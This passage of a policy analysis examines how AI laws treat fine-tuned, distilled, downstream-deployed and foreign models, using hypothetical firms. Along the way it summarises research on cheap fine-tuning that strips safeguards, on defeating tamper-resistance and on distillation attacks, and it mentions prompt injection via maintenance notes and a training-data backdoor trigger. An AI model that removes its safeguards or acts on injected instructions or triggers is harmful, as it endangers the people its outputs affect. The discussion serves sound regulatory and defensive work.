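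Training the customer's version of M took 3.001 × 10^26 FLOP in total, nearly all of it from A. Counted this way, the version is a frontier model, and the customer has arguably trained it.

The customer's best defense is the separate definition of a frontier developer, which covers a person who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The customer used only 10^23 operations. Even if the threshold counts the original run, it would be strange to say that the customer used compute that A had paid for and used months earlier. The customer is therefore probably not a frontier developer in California.

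The answer is less certain under the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315 Engrossed*, which repeat California's cumulative count but omit the words about what the person has used. Both cover anyone who trains a frontier model using computing power that meets the threshold, and a court could read this to include the computing A used.

The difference could be expensive. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the $500 million test in Illinois is based on gross revenue, so income from any business counts. A supermarket chain that fine-tuned M to answer customers' questions could become a large frontier developer and have to write a framework for catastrophic risk.

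An amendment before the Illinois General Assembly would have covered an unaffiliated person who made a modified or derivative version of a model only if that person met the definition of a frontier developer "with respect to that modified or derivative version." It would also have excluded the original developer when someone else made such a version. This exclusion was badly worded, because A could have claimed that it was no longer a frontier developer at all once someone unaffiliated modified M.

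In May 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which proposed deleting the whole rule, and the engrossed bill omits the rule. It would have been better to clarify the rule than to drop it, for example by keeping A responsible for M and counting only the modifier's own compute toward the modifier's threshold.

California's vetoed SB 1047 had a simpler solution. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would also have been covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The customer's fine-tuning would have been below that threshold by a factor of 300, and the customer could have known this without learning anything about M.

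### Does M's compute count toward the small model?

A's October model took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is 1/25 of California's threshold. If M's training compute counted too, the small model would be far above the threshold.

Under the Californian wording, M's training compute probably doesn't count, because the law adds together the compute spent on a model and on later changes to it, and distillation produces a separate model. If A had instead made the small model by cutting parts out of M and training what remained, it would have modified a preceding model, and M's compute would count. Two small models with the same abilities could therefore have different legal status depending on how A made them.

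The European guidelines make a similar distinction. A developer must count the compute used to train any existing weights that it builds into a model, but not the compute used to train a "parent" model for distillation. It must, however, count the compute used to generate non-public training data, including data it discards.

That could matter for A, whose small model is 6 × 10^24 FLOP short of the European threshold of 10^25. If M has a trillion parameters, generating one token takes roughly 2 × 10^12 operations, so A would reach the threshold by having M produce about three trillion tokens. If A kept only the best tenth, it would reach the threshold with 300 billion tokens of training data. A could avoid counting any of this compute by publishing the data, which would also help others copy M.

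A broader argument for covering the small October model in Europe is that it is a version of M and therefore falls under the same duties. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and it treats a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model. But if a distilled model always counted as a version of the original, there would be little need for a rule on how to count compute in distillation. The guidelines do not settle the question.

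An earlier bill in the New York State Senate defined any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. Alston & Bird describes a version that covered a distilled model only if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing.

At the chip performance the European Commission uses in its examples, A's October model would take about 2.2 million chip-hours. That would cost $4.5 million at $2 per chip-hour and $5.6 million at $2.50, so the rental price could decide whether the law applied. New York has since removed the provision on distillation, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, counts compute cumulatively, as California's does, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

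| Rule | A's August update | Small model, October | Customer's fine-tuning, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU act and guidelines | Same model, so A's duties continue | Unclear; below 10^25 FLOP unless it counts as part of M or generating its data took enough compute | Customer is not a provider |
| FRONTIER Act | New report if deployment changes significantly or the model is "new" | Probably not a frontier model | Customer's status unclear; A reports when it first offers fine-tuning |
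| California's SB 53 | New report if the change is substantial under A's own test | Probably not a frontier model | Customer is probably not a frontier developer |

### How little fine-tuning removes safeguards

These compute thresholds can miss dangerous changes because such changes don't need much compute. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples. This cost less than $0.20, and the model then complied with almost any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less. A's November customer might therefore make M less safe without meaning to.

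Developers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, for example by training the model against simulated attacks so that later attempts to restore a dangerous ability fail. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to an attack, such as shuffling the training data differently, could defeat defenses that had looked strong in their inventors' tests. A regulator should therefore be wary of approving a model on the developer's claim that it is tamper-resistant.

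Leaving dangerous material out of the training data resists fine-tuning better than safeguards added after training. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering out text that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore this knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training could withstand. They also did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks.

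But the models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. The models were also much smaller than frontier models, and a more capable model might work out some of what the filter had removed. Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking, because finding a flaw in software takes much the same knowledge as writing software.

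Even the attack that used the most compute took only about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, using the European guidelines' estimate of six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The same attack on a trillion-parameter model would take about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a fiftieth of what A's customer used and about 1/55,000 of the one-third threshold for M. The one-third rule is therefore almost useless for finding people who remove safeguards, though it may be a reasonable way to decide who should write documentation.

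A reviewer can at least test for this before release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI made the company's open model gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They used reinforcement learning with web browsing for biology and trained the model on hacking challenges for cybersecurity. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both areas. OpenAI ran the study on its own product, and outsiders may find better methods later. Still, a regulator deciding whether A may publish a model's weights should ask what the model can do after this kind of training, since its ordinary safeguards will not last.

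### How much distillation transfers

Distillation can pass on a large part of an expensive model's ability. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to help produce about 800,000 training examples, then fine-tuned smaller models on them (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 79.8 percent for R1, which has 671 billion. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with extensive reinforcement learning instead of distillation scored only 47 percent.

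Training on a few well-chosen examples can also improve a model substantially. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 difficult questions, each with reasoning produced by a Google Gemini model. They used these to train a 32-billion-parameter model, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. Its score on the same competition rose from 26.7 to 56.7 percent, partly because they also made it generate longer reasoning. The training took around 10^19 FLOP by the European formula for counting chip use.

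The AIME has only 30 problems a year, and both teams started from models that had already been trained on a lot of mathematics. A student model may learn to reason like its teacher without acquiring all the teacher's knowledge, so these results don't show that someone could copy M's most dangerous abilities as cheaply.

Outsiders can also distil a model if they collect enough of its answers. In *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The total is about 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used in its own distillation experiment.

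These attributions come from Anthropic, and they support the strict export controls on China that the company favors. Anthropic also can't see how much the exchanges improved the other companies' models. But distillation doesn't require stolen weights, so even SL5 security would not stop it. A model made this way may fall below the threshold if the rule ignores the parent model's compute, and the company that made it never sought anyone's approval.

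### Why a regulator cannot recall open weights

A can reverse the August update to M and switch off the customer's version, which runs on A's computers, but it can't take back the small model whose weights it publishes in October.

If the regulator withdraws approval of a published model, A has to stop offering it, and websites that host the weights can delete them. But people who have already downloaded a copy can keep running it on their own machines, where A can't switch it off or count its users. They can also rename it, fine-tune it or merge it with another model, so a later search for the original file may not find it. An order binds only people the government can identify and reach, which excludes many of those abroad.

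The same problem affects safety patches. When A finds a way around M's safeguards, it can fix M for everyone at once. But if it publishes a corrected version of the small model, users who prefer the old one have no reason to switch.

Publishing weights is therefore the decision that most needs prior review, but A's October release gets the least scrutiny under the existing rules. The small model falls below the American thresholds and probably below the European one. Because its weights are open, it may also qualify for the EU act's exemption from some documentation duties, which is unavailable to models with systemic risk. The Commission could designate it as a model with systemic risk, but if it did so only after October, copies would already be in circulation.

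An approval scheme could fix much of this by requiring developers to get permission before publishing the weights of any model distilled from an approved one, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The reviewer would test the model after malicious fine-tuning and compare it with models that people can already download. A small model that adds nothing to what is freely available should pass quickly. For more capable models, the regulator could require A to offer the model through its own service for some months before publishing the weights, while A can still withdraw it if users find a serious danger.

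### What a firm license can do about copies

A license could require A, before publishing any model, however small, to test what an attacker could turn it into and have a senior officer approve the publication. It could also require A to screen fine-tuning jobs, retest customers' versions and look for accounts that collect answers on a large scale.

These conditions work only if the license covers A's smaller models. The FRONTIER Act's safety framework would apply to each *frontier* model of a large developer, so it would probably not cover the October model, even though the Act plainly covers A. A licensing law that copied this wording would lose one of the main advantages of regulating the firm.

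Once the model is published, the license has little effect. Someone who downloads the small model and spends a few hundred dollars removing its safeguards is far below a $1 billion spending threshold and has no license to revoke. The government could punish A for publishing carelessly, and that threat might make other developers more careful, but closing A would not remove the copies already downloaded. If A had tested the model properly and the attack was new, the government might have nobody to punish except the attacker, whom it would have to pursue under ordinary criminal law.

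Lowering the threshold until it covered such people would mean licensing many students, hobbyists and small businesses, most of whom fine-tune models for harmless reasons. It makes more sense to put the burden on the developer before it publishes a model, and to prohibit particular acts afterwards, such as knowingly distributing a version trained to help make weapons. Such a prohibition requires no license or approval, and it would apply to the modifier regardless of how much compute they used.

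## Companies that build on or deploy someone else's model

Most companies that build on M send it requests through A's service and build a product around the answers. They never change M's weights, and the rules on fine-tuning and distillation don't apply to them. Their products can still make M more dangerous. For example, M can usually do more harm through a program that controls a water pump than through a chatbot that gives bad advice about one.

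Suppose B, a small software company, connects M to industrial control systems, the computers that operate pumps, valves and other machinery. B's product lets M read the sensors in a water treatment plant and adjust how much chlorine goes into the water. B has not retrained M, and A did not design M for this purpose. B sells the product to 30 water utilities.

### What a deployer adds

B has given M tools, so an error can now affect the water supply as well as the text on a screen. B has also given M autonomy, so M can repeat the same mistake all night if nobody checks each adjustment. M reads the plant's maintenance notes, and an attacker who can write a note could hide instructions in it. Because chlorine is a poisonous gas, A's filters may keep blocking ordinary questions about it until B asks A to switch them off. The plant's operators are also new users of M, and they have never seen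 A's terms.

Tools and surrounding software can also make a model more capable. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study of techniques such as tool use and better prompting. Most of the techniques improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have.

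Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a downstream change had hurt someone, though they note that it is hard to prove the change was the cause. Still, OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face breach suggest that ChatGPT's standard instructions and software considerably restrain its models, and a deployer that replaces those instructions and software with its own may lose much of that restraint.

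### Conditions that travel with the model

A regulator could approve M for general use but forbid anyone to connect it to industrial equipment unless a person confirms each command. Aviation has a similar system for modified aircraft. Williams and colleagues explain that a company adding new wingtips to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate and must show how the change affects the whole aircraft. Minor changes get lighter treatment. B could likewise apply for a supplement to M's approval after testing M together with a plant's controls.

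The conditions of A's approval would not automatically bind B. American doctors, for example, may prescribe an approved drug for purposes the FDA never reviewed. To bind B, the statute would have to make it illegal for anyone to run M outside those conditions. The regulator could then fine B or order it to disconnect M, while A and its other customers continued to use it.

This mechanism handles resale best, because the condition applies to M no matter who runs it. But a utility that buys B's product through a reseller may not know that M is inside. European food law deals with a similar problem by requiring each business to record who supplied a food and which businesses bought it, so that officials can trace a contaminated ingredient in both directions. An AI regulator could require similar records, and could also require A to supply directions for use, as American makers of food additives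 must.

The main weakness is that such uses are hard to detect. A sees the requests that B sends, but a command to raise the chlorine dose may look the same whether B is running a plant or a simulation. The regulator might not find out until B applied for permission, somebody complained or an inspector visited. An inspector at the plant could find the connection fairly easily, so an AI regulator would need help from the officials who already oversee water utilities.

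### Contract terms that the developer must enforce

If company B builds on or deploys company A's model, A's firm license binds B only indirectly, through A's contracts. The regulator can require A to put certain terms in those contracts, check that customers comply, and cut off those that don't. Jayapal's charter might bind B directly, since B could itself count as an "AI company."

Williams and colleagues list several duties that a law could place on A: vetting customers before giving them more powerful access, monitoring what they do, and prohibiting dangerous changes. A could also have to leave a safety margin in its risk assessment for capabilities that customers are likely to add. Smith had already suggested in 2024 that a license could require monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

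OpenAI already gives different users different levels of access to its models' hacking capabilities. The public version of GPT-6 Astra can review code for security flaws but not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Approved users can get more capabilities through the Daybreak program. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders general models without the usual filters on cybersecurity requests, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research. Under the plan in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities went first to a small group of testers, and Blue customers were due to get them later.

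On OpenAI's own set of advanced hacking requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent with its filters on and 2 percent with Blue access, which removes them. Removing the filters made little difference here because Sol itself still refused most of the requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specially trained model available through Red access, completed 95 percent. Who gets GPT-5.6-Cyber therefore matters much more than who gets Sol without filters.

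OpenAI checks the identities of Daybreak customers, monitors them, restricts them to approved uses and requires legal attestations. Since September 1, individual users have also needed hardware security keys. OpenAI advises customers, as a best practice, to run security work in isolated environments without access to sensitive production systems. A utility that connected a Daybreak model to a live plant would ignore that advice but might not break its contract.

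If developer A's contract with customer B banned using the model for industrial control without written permission, A could sue B for breaking the ban or cut off B's access. The regulator could punish only A, for failing to enforce the ban. Williams and colleagues consider this a serious disadvantage because the regulator may be unable to stop a dangerous modification directly. A might also be lenient with a customer that pays well, and refuse a small one like B because its fees would not justify the legal risk.

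People who drank the contaminated water would have no contract with A or B. They could sue for negligence, but would have to show which company had failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. That would be difficult without access to both companies' records.

Resale makes the terms harder to enforce. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that approved companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco can build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their own products. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* lists Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike among the other partners, and reports that OpenAI says the partners will use the models to protect their customers. OpenAI can vet Cisco, but a company that buys Cisco's product may have no contract with OpenAI. To bind that company, OpenAI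 would have to make Cisco pass on OpenAI's terms and rely on Cisco to enforce them.

Likewise, A could act against a careless utility only through B. If B did nothing, A could cut B off, but the other 29 utilities would lose the product too. B could also switch to one of A's rivals. A law could forbid developers from serving customers with a record of violations, but Williams and colleagues point out that this would require a central register.

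### Side effects of control by the developer

A developer's safeguards can create problems for a deployer. OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorized actions, and when the monitor interrupts a task in ChatGPT, it may ask the user to review the action. When another company's software uses Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. OpenAI warns that this can happen to legitimate work, including long-running tasks. If A had a similar monitor, it could stop M halfway through a change to the chlorine dose. B would need a backup that kept the plant safe without M, and A would have no way to check that B had one.

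Developers also decide who gets access, often without explaining their choices. According to Fortune (2026), the testers with full access to Astra's cyber capabilities included the U.S. government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organizations. Dataconomy (2026) reported in April that Anthropic initially restricted Mythos to around 50 organizations.

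Restricting access to frontier models can leave defenders without help. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told ITPro, in *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*, that Hugging Face's responders could not use frontier models during the July attack. He thought Daybreak Blue fixed this. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports in *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* that other researchers complain that Blue is still too limited and that attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

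Access can be very useful to defenders. Two European Union cybersecurity bodies reviewed 27 software projects with frontier models, including some obtained through Daybreak. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and found 95 percent of them genuine. OpenAI has an interest in reporting good results, but the maintainers had no obvious reason to confirm flaws that did not exist.

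OpenAI is now extending access to organizations that run essential services. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for the people who defend them. In November it also announced a partnership with Dragos, which specializes in securing industrial systems. A licensing authority that requires developers to restrict access should therefore also require them to publish their criteria and let rejected applicants appeal. Otherwise a private company could decide which water utilities get the best defenses without having to justify its choices.

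### Duties on the deployer itself

A law could instead bind B directly. Williams and colleagues sketch a test with three questions:

- Is the original model already regulated?
- Has the downstream developer knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way?
- If not, does the developer have some other reason to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk?

A company would be covered if the answer was yes to the first question and to either of the others. It would have to register with the regulator, describe its changes, and show either that they did not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the risk, for example by confining the model to a restricted environment.

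M is regulated and B did not change M's safeguards, so B's status depends on the third question. If A's documentation warned against letting M control industrial equipment, B would clearly be covered. If A had never considered that use, B would have to judge the risk itself and could make a mistake in good faith.

The test also leaves out companies that use or resell a model without modifying it. B's control software counts as a modification because Williams and colleagues include changes to the software around a model. But the test would not cover a company that resold access to an unmodified M to customers A had rejected, even though the company had made M more dangerous by bringing it new users. A direct duty to vet customers would have to apply to resellers too.

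The EU AI Act divides duties between A, which developed model M, and B, which built an AI system around it. A must give B documentation about M and cooperate so that B can meet its own obligations. B is not the provider of a new model, because it has done no retraining and the European Commission's one-third rule counts only compute. But B is the provider of the AI system. If that system is a safety component of a water supply, B will have to manage its risks and provide for human oversight once the act's rules for high-risk systems take effect. Under Article 25, a reseller that puts its own name on a high-risk system can take over the provider's duties, so a resold system still has a responsible company.

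Direct duties let a regulator inspect and punish the company that made the dangerous choice, but they would cover a great many companies. The number of organizations using Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from just over 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023. Williams and colleagues worry that compliance costs would fall hardest on small companies, and that too few experts would be available to produce or check so many safety assessments.

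HB 1709, a Texas bill considered in 2025, would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected decisions on matters such as jobs and loans. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill could have covered an employer who used a language model to help draft a job advertisement.

A narrower law could cover only companies that let a frontier model control critical infrastructure or a few other dangerous systems. Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developer, then regulate downstream developers if modified models still caused enough harm. That is sensible for a company that customizes a chatbot to sell shoes, but too slow for B, because regulation might come only after a town's water had been contaminated.

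The three mechanisms would apply to B as follows.

| Mechanism | Who could detect a breach | Who could act against B | If B's product is resold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on M's approval | Inspectors at the plant; A only from B's requests | The regulator, if the statute binds everyone who runs M | The conditions still apply, but the buyer may not know of them |
| Contract terms under A's license | A, from B's requests | A; the regulator can act only against A | A depends on B to pass on the terms and enforce them |
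| Duties on B | The regulator, from B's registration and inspections | The regulator | The buyer needs duties of its own |

### Unforeseen uses and hidden defects

Nobody who reviews M in June can list every machine that someone might later connect to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this problem against laws that regulate particular uses of AI, because legislators would have to identify the main risks of each use in advance. It applies equally to model approvals that list forbidden uses and to developer contracts that try to do the same.

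A regulator could partly avoid the problem by describing the kind of control M has. For example, it could require extra review whenever M can cause physical effects that a person could not quickly reverse. That would cover a chlorine pump, a railway signal and machines not yet invented. It would still miss dangers that depend on information, such as a product that gives M access to unpublished research on viruses.

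Leaving everything to deployers has the opposite weakness because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, users can rarely detect dangerous properties that a model acquired in training. Suppose an attacker planted material in M's training data that makes M misbehave when it reads a certain phrase. B could simulate a thousand days at the plant without using the phrase. B also cannot examine M's weights or training data, so its signed statement that M has no hidden defects would provide very little assurance.

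But B could limit the damage from a defect without finding it, for example by installing a separate device that caps the chlorine dose regardless of M's output. A could not do this from a distance, since it doesn't know how much each pump can safely deliver. It therefore makes most sense to make A responsible for testing M and telling customers about its weaknesses, and B responsible for what M can control and what happens when it fails.

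Each company also needs information from the other. If M raises the dose at one plant for no apparent reason, B may suspect a faulty sensor, while A could check whether M has behaved oddly for other customers. A licensed developer can use its contracts to require customers to report such incidents, but the regulator will then learn of an incident only if A passes the report on. A would have a commercial reason to blame B's software, so the law should require B to report serious incidents to the regulator as well as to A.

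## Foreign developers and imported models

Company B could also have built its chlorine controller on a model from abroad. Suppose that in December a foreign laboratory, F, offers a rival to M that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. F has no offices, staff or servers in its customers' countries.

A regulator can inspect a domestic developer's offices, question its engineers and read its records, and a court can fine it and collect the money. A foreign developer with no staff or assets in the country can ignore all of this. Courts rarely collect another country's regulatory fines, and the developer's own government might forbid it to hand over records. The regulating government still controls its own market, so it can forbid local customers to buy the developer's service and local companies to host or resell it. It has much less control if the developer publishes the model's weights, because people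 can download them without buying anything.

### How far behind open and Chinese models are

This matters because foreign models are not years behind American ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. On Epoch's index, which combines many tests, the gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the strongest open models in its data are Chinese, although some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are not open.

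The estimate of the gap is rough. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is 148 to 159 points, which is wider than the gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also noted that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts that may degrade them.

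Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately in July. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the leading American models of February. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from the previous November. AISI therefore put open models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

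AISI treats the result for long attacks as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer simulations. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. Unlike well-protected real networks, the simulated ones had no active defenders. AISI tested only hacking, and it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not try hard to get their best performance. It declined to predict whether open models would match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

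Later tests suggest that this jump was hard to copy quickly. CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. They gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages, and it never ran code of its choice on the target. The most capable models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Kimi K3 did complete the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. That is near the top of AISI's range, but the two groups used different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap grew.

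Estimates of how far even a single model trails the frontier can vary widely. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, AISI put it five months behind on short hacking tasks, and DeepSeek itself conceded three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. These estimates suggest that the best open models trail by roughly four to eight months.

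A model that far behind can still be dangerous. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

Compute thresholds miss many of these models. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below even the European threshold. It scored 148 on Epoch's index, close to GPT-5's 150, although Epoch's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is about 11 times as high. Epoch gives no compute figures for the newest Chinese models. F's model used about 14 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, so it is an easier case for regulators than several real models.

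### The EU act's representative

The EU AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever they are based (*Article 2*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). According to the law firm Slaughter and May, legislators also covered foreign AI systems whose output people use in the Union, partly to stop companies from circumventing the act.

A foreign developer may be out of regulators' reach, so the EU requires a local contact. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the rule, which requires the developer to appoint an authorized representative in the Union, by written mandate, before placing a model on the market. Friedl (2025) notes that EU laws on privacy, online platforms and medical devices already use such representatives.

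The representative must check that F has drawn up its technical documents and met its other duties, keep copies of the documents for ten years, and help the AI Office with any investigation. If it has reason to think F is breaking the act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why, according to the guide *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The resignation rule could give the Commission an early warning, but the warning would come just as the Commission lost its only contact in the Union. The representative also has only F's paperwork, without access to its computers or staff. It can notice that a careless company has left out a test report, but has little chance of discovering that a dishonest one has invented the results.

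F's model is at eight times the threshold for systemic risk, so if F offers a hosted service in Europe, it would need a representative, have to notify the Commission, and owe the same safety duties as A. Publishing the weights would change F's formal duties little, because *Article 54* exempts developers of models under a free and open-source license from needing a representative only if the models do not present systemic risk. At Kimi K2.5's estimated compute, its developer would probably not need a representative unless the Commission designated the model as presenting systemic risk.

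A foreign developer might try to avoid the EU AI Act by publishing its model's weights under a license that forbids European use. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product for that market becomes the model's provider. This gives the Commission a company it can hold responsible, but a small European company could then owe duties for a model it had no part in training.

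### Who counts as a developer in American law

The FRONTIER Act, in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a frontier developer as "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a large enough model. The definition does not require the entity to be American. A Chinese company that sold access to American customers would clearly qualify if it used more than 10^26 operations to train its model. A foreign company that only posted its model's weights online might argue that it was not operating in American commerce.

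The bill does not require an American representative, and a large foreign developer could register contacts who are all abroad. California's SB 53 also has no test of nationality or location. It applies to any "person" who trains a frontier model, but a court could hear a case only if the company had some connection to California.

The foreign company F trained its model with 8 × 10^25 operations, a fifth below the 10^26 threshold, so the model falls outside both laws whether F hosts it or publishes the weights. Both laws count later training, so F would cross the threshold if it used more than 2 × 10^25 further operations on reinforcement learning. But American officials could not inspect F's computers to check, and F would have good reason to report a figure just under the threshold.

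If F does cross the threshold and the Secretary of Commerce orders it to suspend the model, F might ignore the fines. But the order would also bind anyone who knew about it and acted "in concert or participation" with F. An American cloud company that hosted the model on F's behalf would probably have to stop. A company that had downloaded the weights independently could argue that it was not acting with F, though the Secretary might answer that publishing weights invites others to deploy them.

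California would have fewer ways to enforce its law against a foreign developer. CSIS points out that SB 53 and New York's law put duties only on developers, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered companies that supply computing power. If a foreign developer ignores SB 53, the state can't hold a local host or distributor responsible under it.

The FRONTIER Act would leave federal officials freer to restrict F's model than A's. The Act confines officials to its emergency procedure for imminent catastrophic risks, but this limit protects only frontier developers. F is not one, so the President could use any other power he had, such as trade or national security law, to restrict its model without following that procedure.

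### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Governments have already restricted a foreign AI service, for reasons largely unrelated to the model's capabilities. After DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the company what it did with users' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered the company under EU privacy law to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

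DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea's privacy regulator. It appointed a local representative, admitted that it had partly neglected Korean privacy law, and suspended new downloads of its app in February. It resumed them in April after changing its practices. Australia banned DeepSeek from federal government systems and devices on security grounds but left private citizens free to use it.

In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner put pressure on distributors instead. She reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, because it sent users' data to China without adequate protection. The two companies then had to decide whether to remove it.

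These cases show that a government can quickly restrict an app or a website, but they are weaker precedents for downloadable models. A European company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers sends no data to China, so most of the privacy objection disappears, but any ability the model has to help hackers remains. A government that wanted to restrict the weights would need a law about dangerous capabilities.

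### Four points of control

A government could require a foreign developer to hold a license, require approval of the developer's model before sale, put duties on local companies that host or distribute the model, or accept the decision of the developer's home regulator.

Requiring a license would let the government make inspections a condition of doing business. This approach has worked in auditing. For years China kept American inspectors from examining the Chinese accounting firms that audit companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to end trading in those companies' shares, and in 2022 the inspectors got full access for the first time. But those companies badly wanted American investors, and F might care less about American customers. F's government would also probably guard a leading AI laboratory more closely than an accounting firm.

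Model approval depends less on F's cooperation, because a regulator can learn a great deal from the model alone. CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 without any authority over Z.ai, as it had DeepSeek V4 Pro. Models with published weights are the easiest to test, since the regulator has the exact file and can run it as often as it likes. Hosted models are harder to test, and CAISI and AISI ran only some of their hacking tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. F could also quietly switch to a different model after passing review, and no inspector could visit its servers to check.

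A government can regulate foreign models through local hosts and distributors, which have offices, assets and licenses to lose. For example, it could forbid cloud companies to offer any foreign model that had not passed its tests. Large models need a lot of expensive hardware, so most businesses would rather rent access than run one. The EU AI Act makes little use of this option, however. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Act's duties for importers and distributors apply to AI systems but not to general-purpose models. A European cloud company that merely offers F's model therefore has no duty as an importer to check that F complied.

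Controls on hosts will also miss more models as hardware improves. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year, so an attacker who waits that long doesn't need a cloud company.

Accepting the home regulator's decision would be the cheapest option for everyone. Regulators could also divide the work, as they do for medicines. The United States and the European Union accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but each decides for itself whether to approve a drug. AI regulators could similarly rely on the home country to inspect the company, which is hard to do from abroad, and test the model themselves, which is much easier. The FRONTIER Act has no procedure for recognizing a foreign regulator's findings.

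Such an arrangement works only if the home regulator checks for the same dangers. A regulator that reviews chatbots mainly for forbidden political content might never test whether they can hack. Recognition also spreads a regulator's mistakes abroad. Other countries had largely accepted the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, and both of its fatal crashes happened outside the United States.

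The table applies the four options to F, assuming a law that covers its model.

| Point of control | F offers a hosted service | F publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| License for F | The government can bar sales until F admits inspectors | F loses little by refusing if it sells nothing in the country |
| Approval of F's model | F must give testers access, and could change the model afterwards | The regulator can test the exact file and stop local sales, but not downloads |
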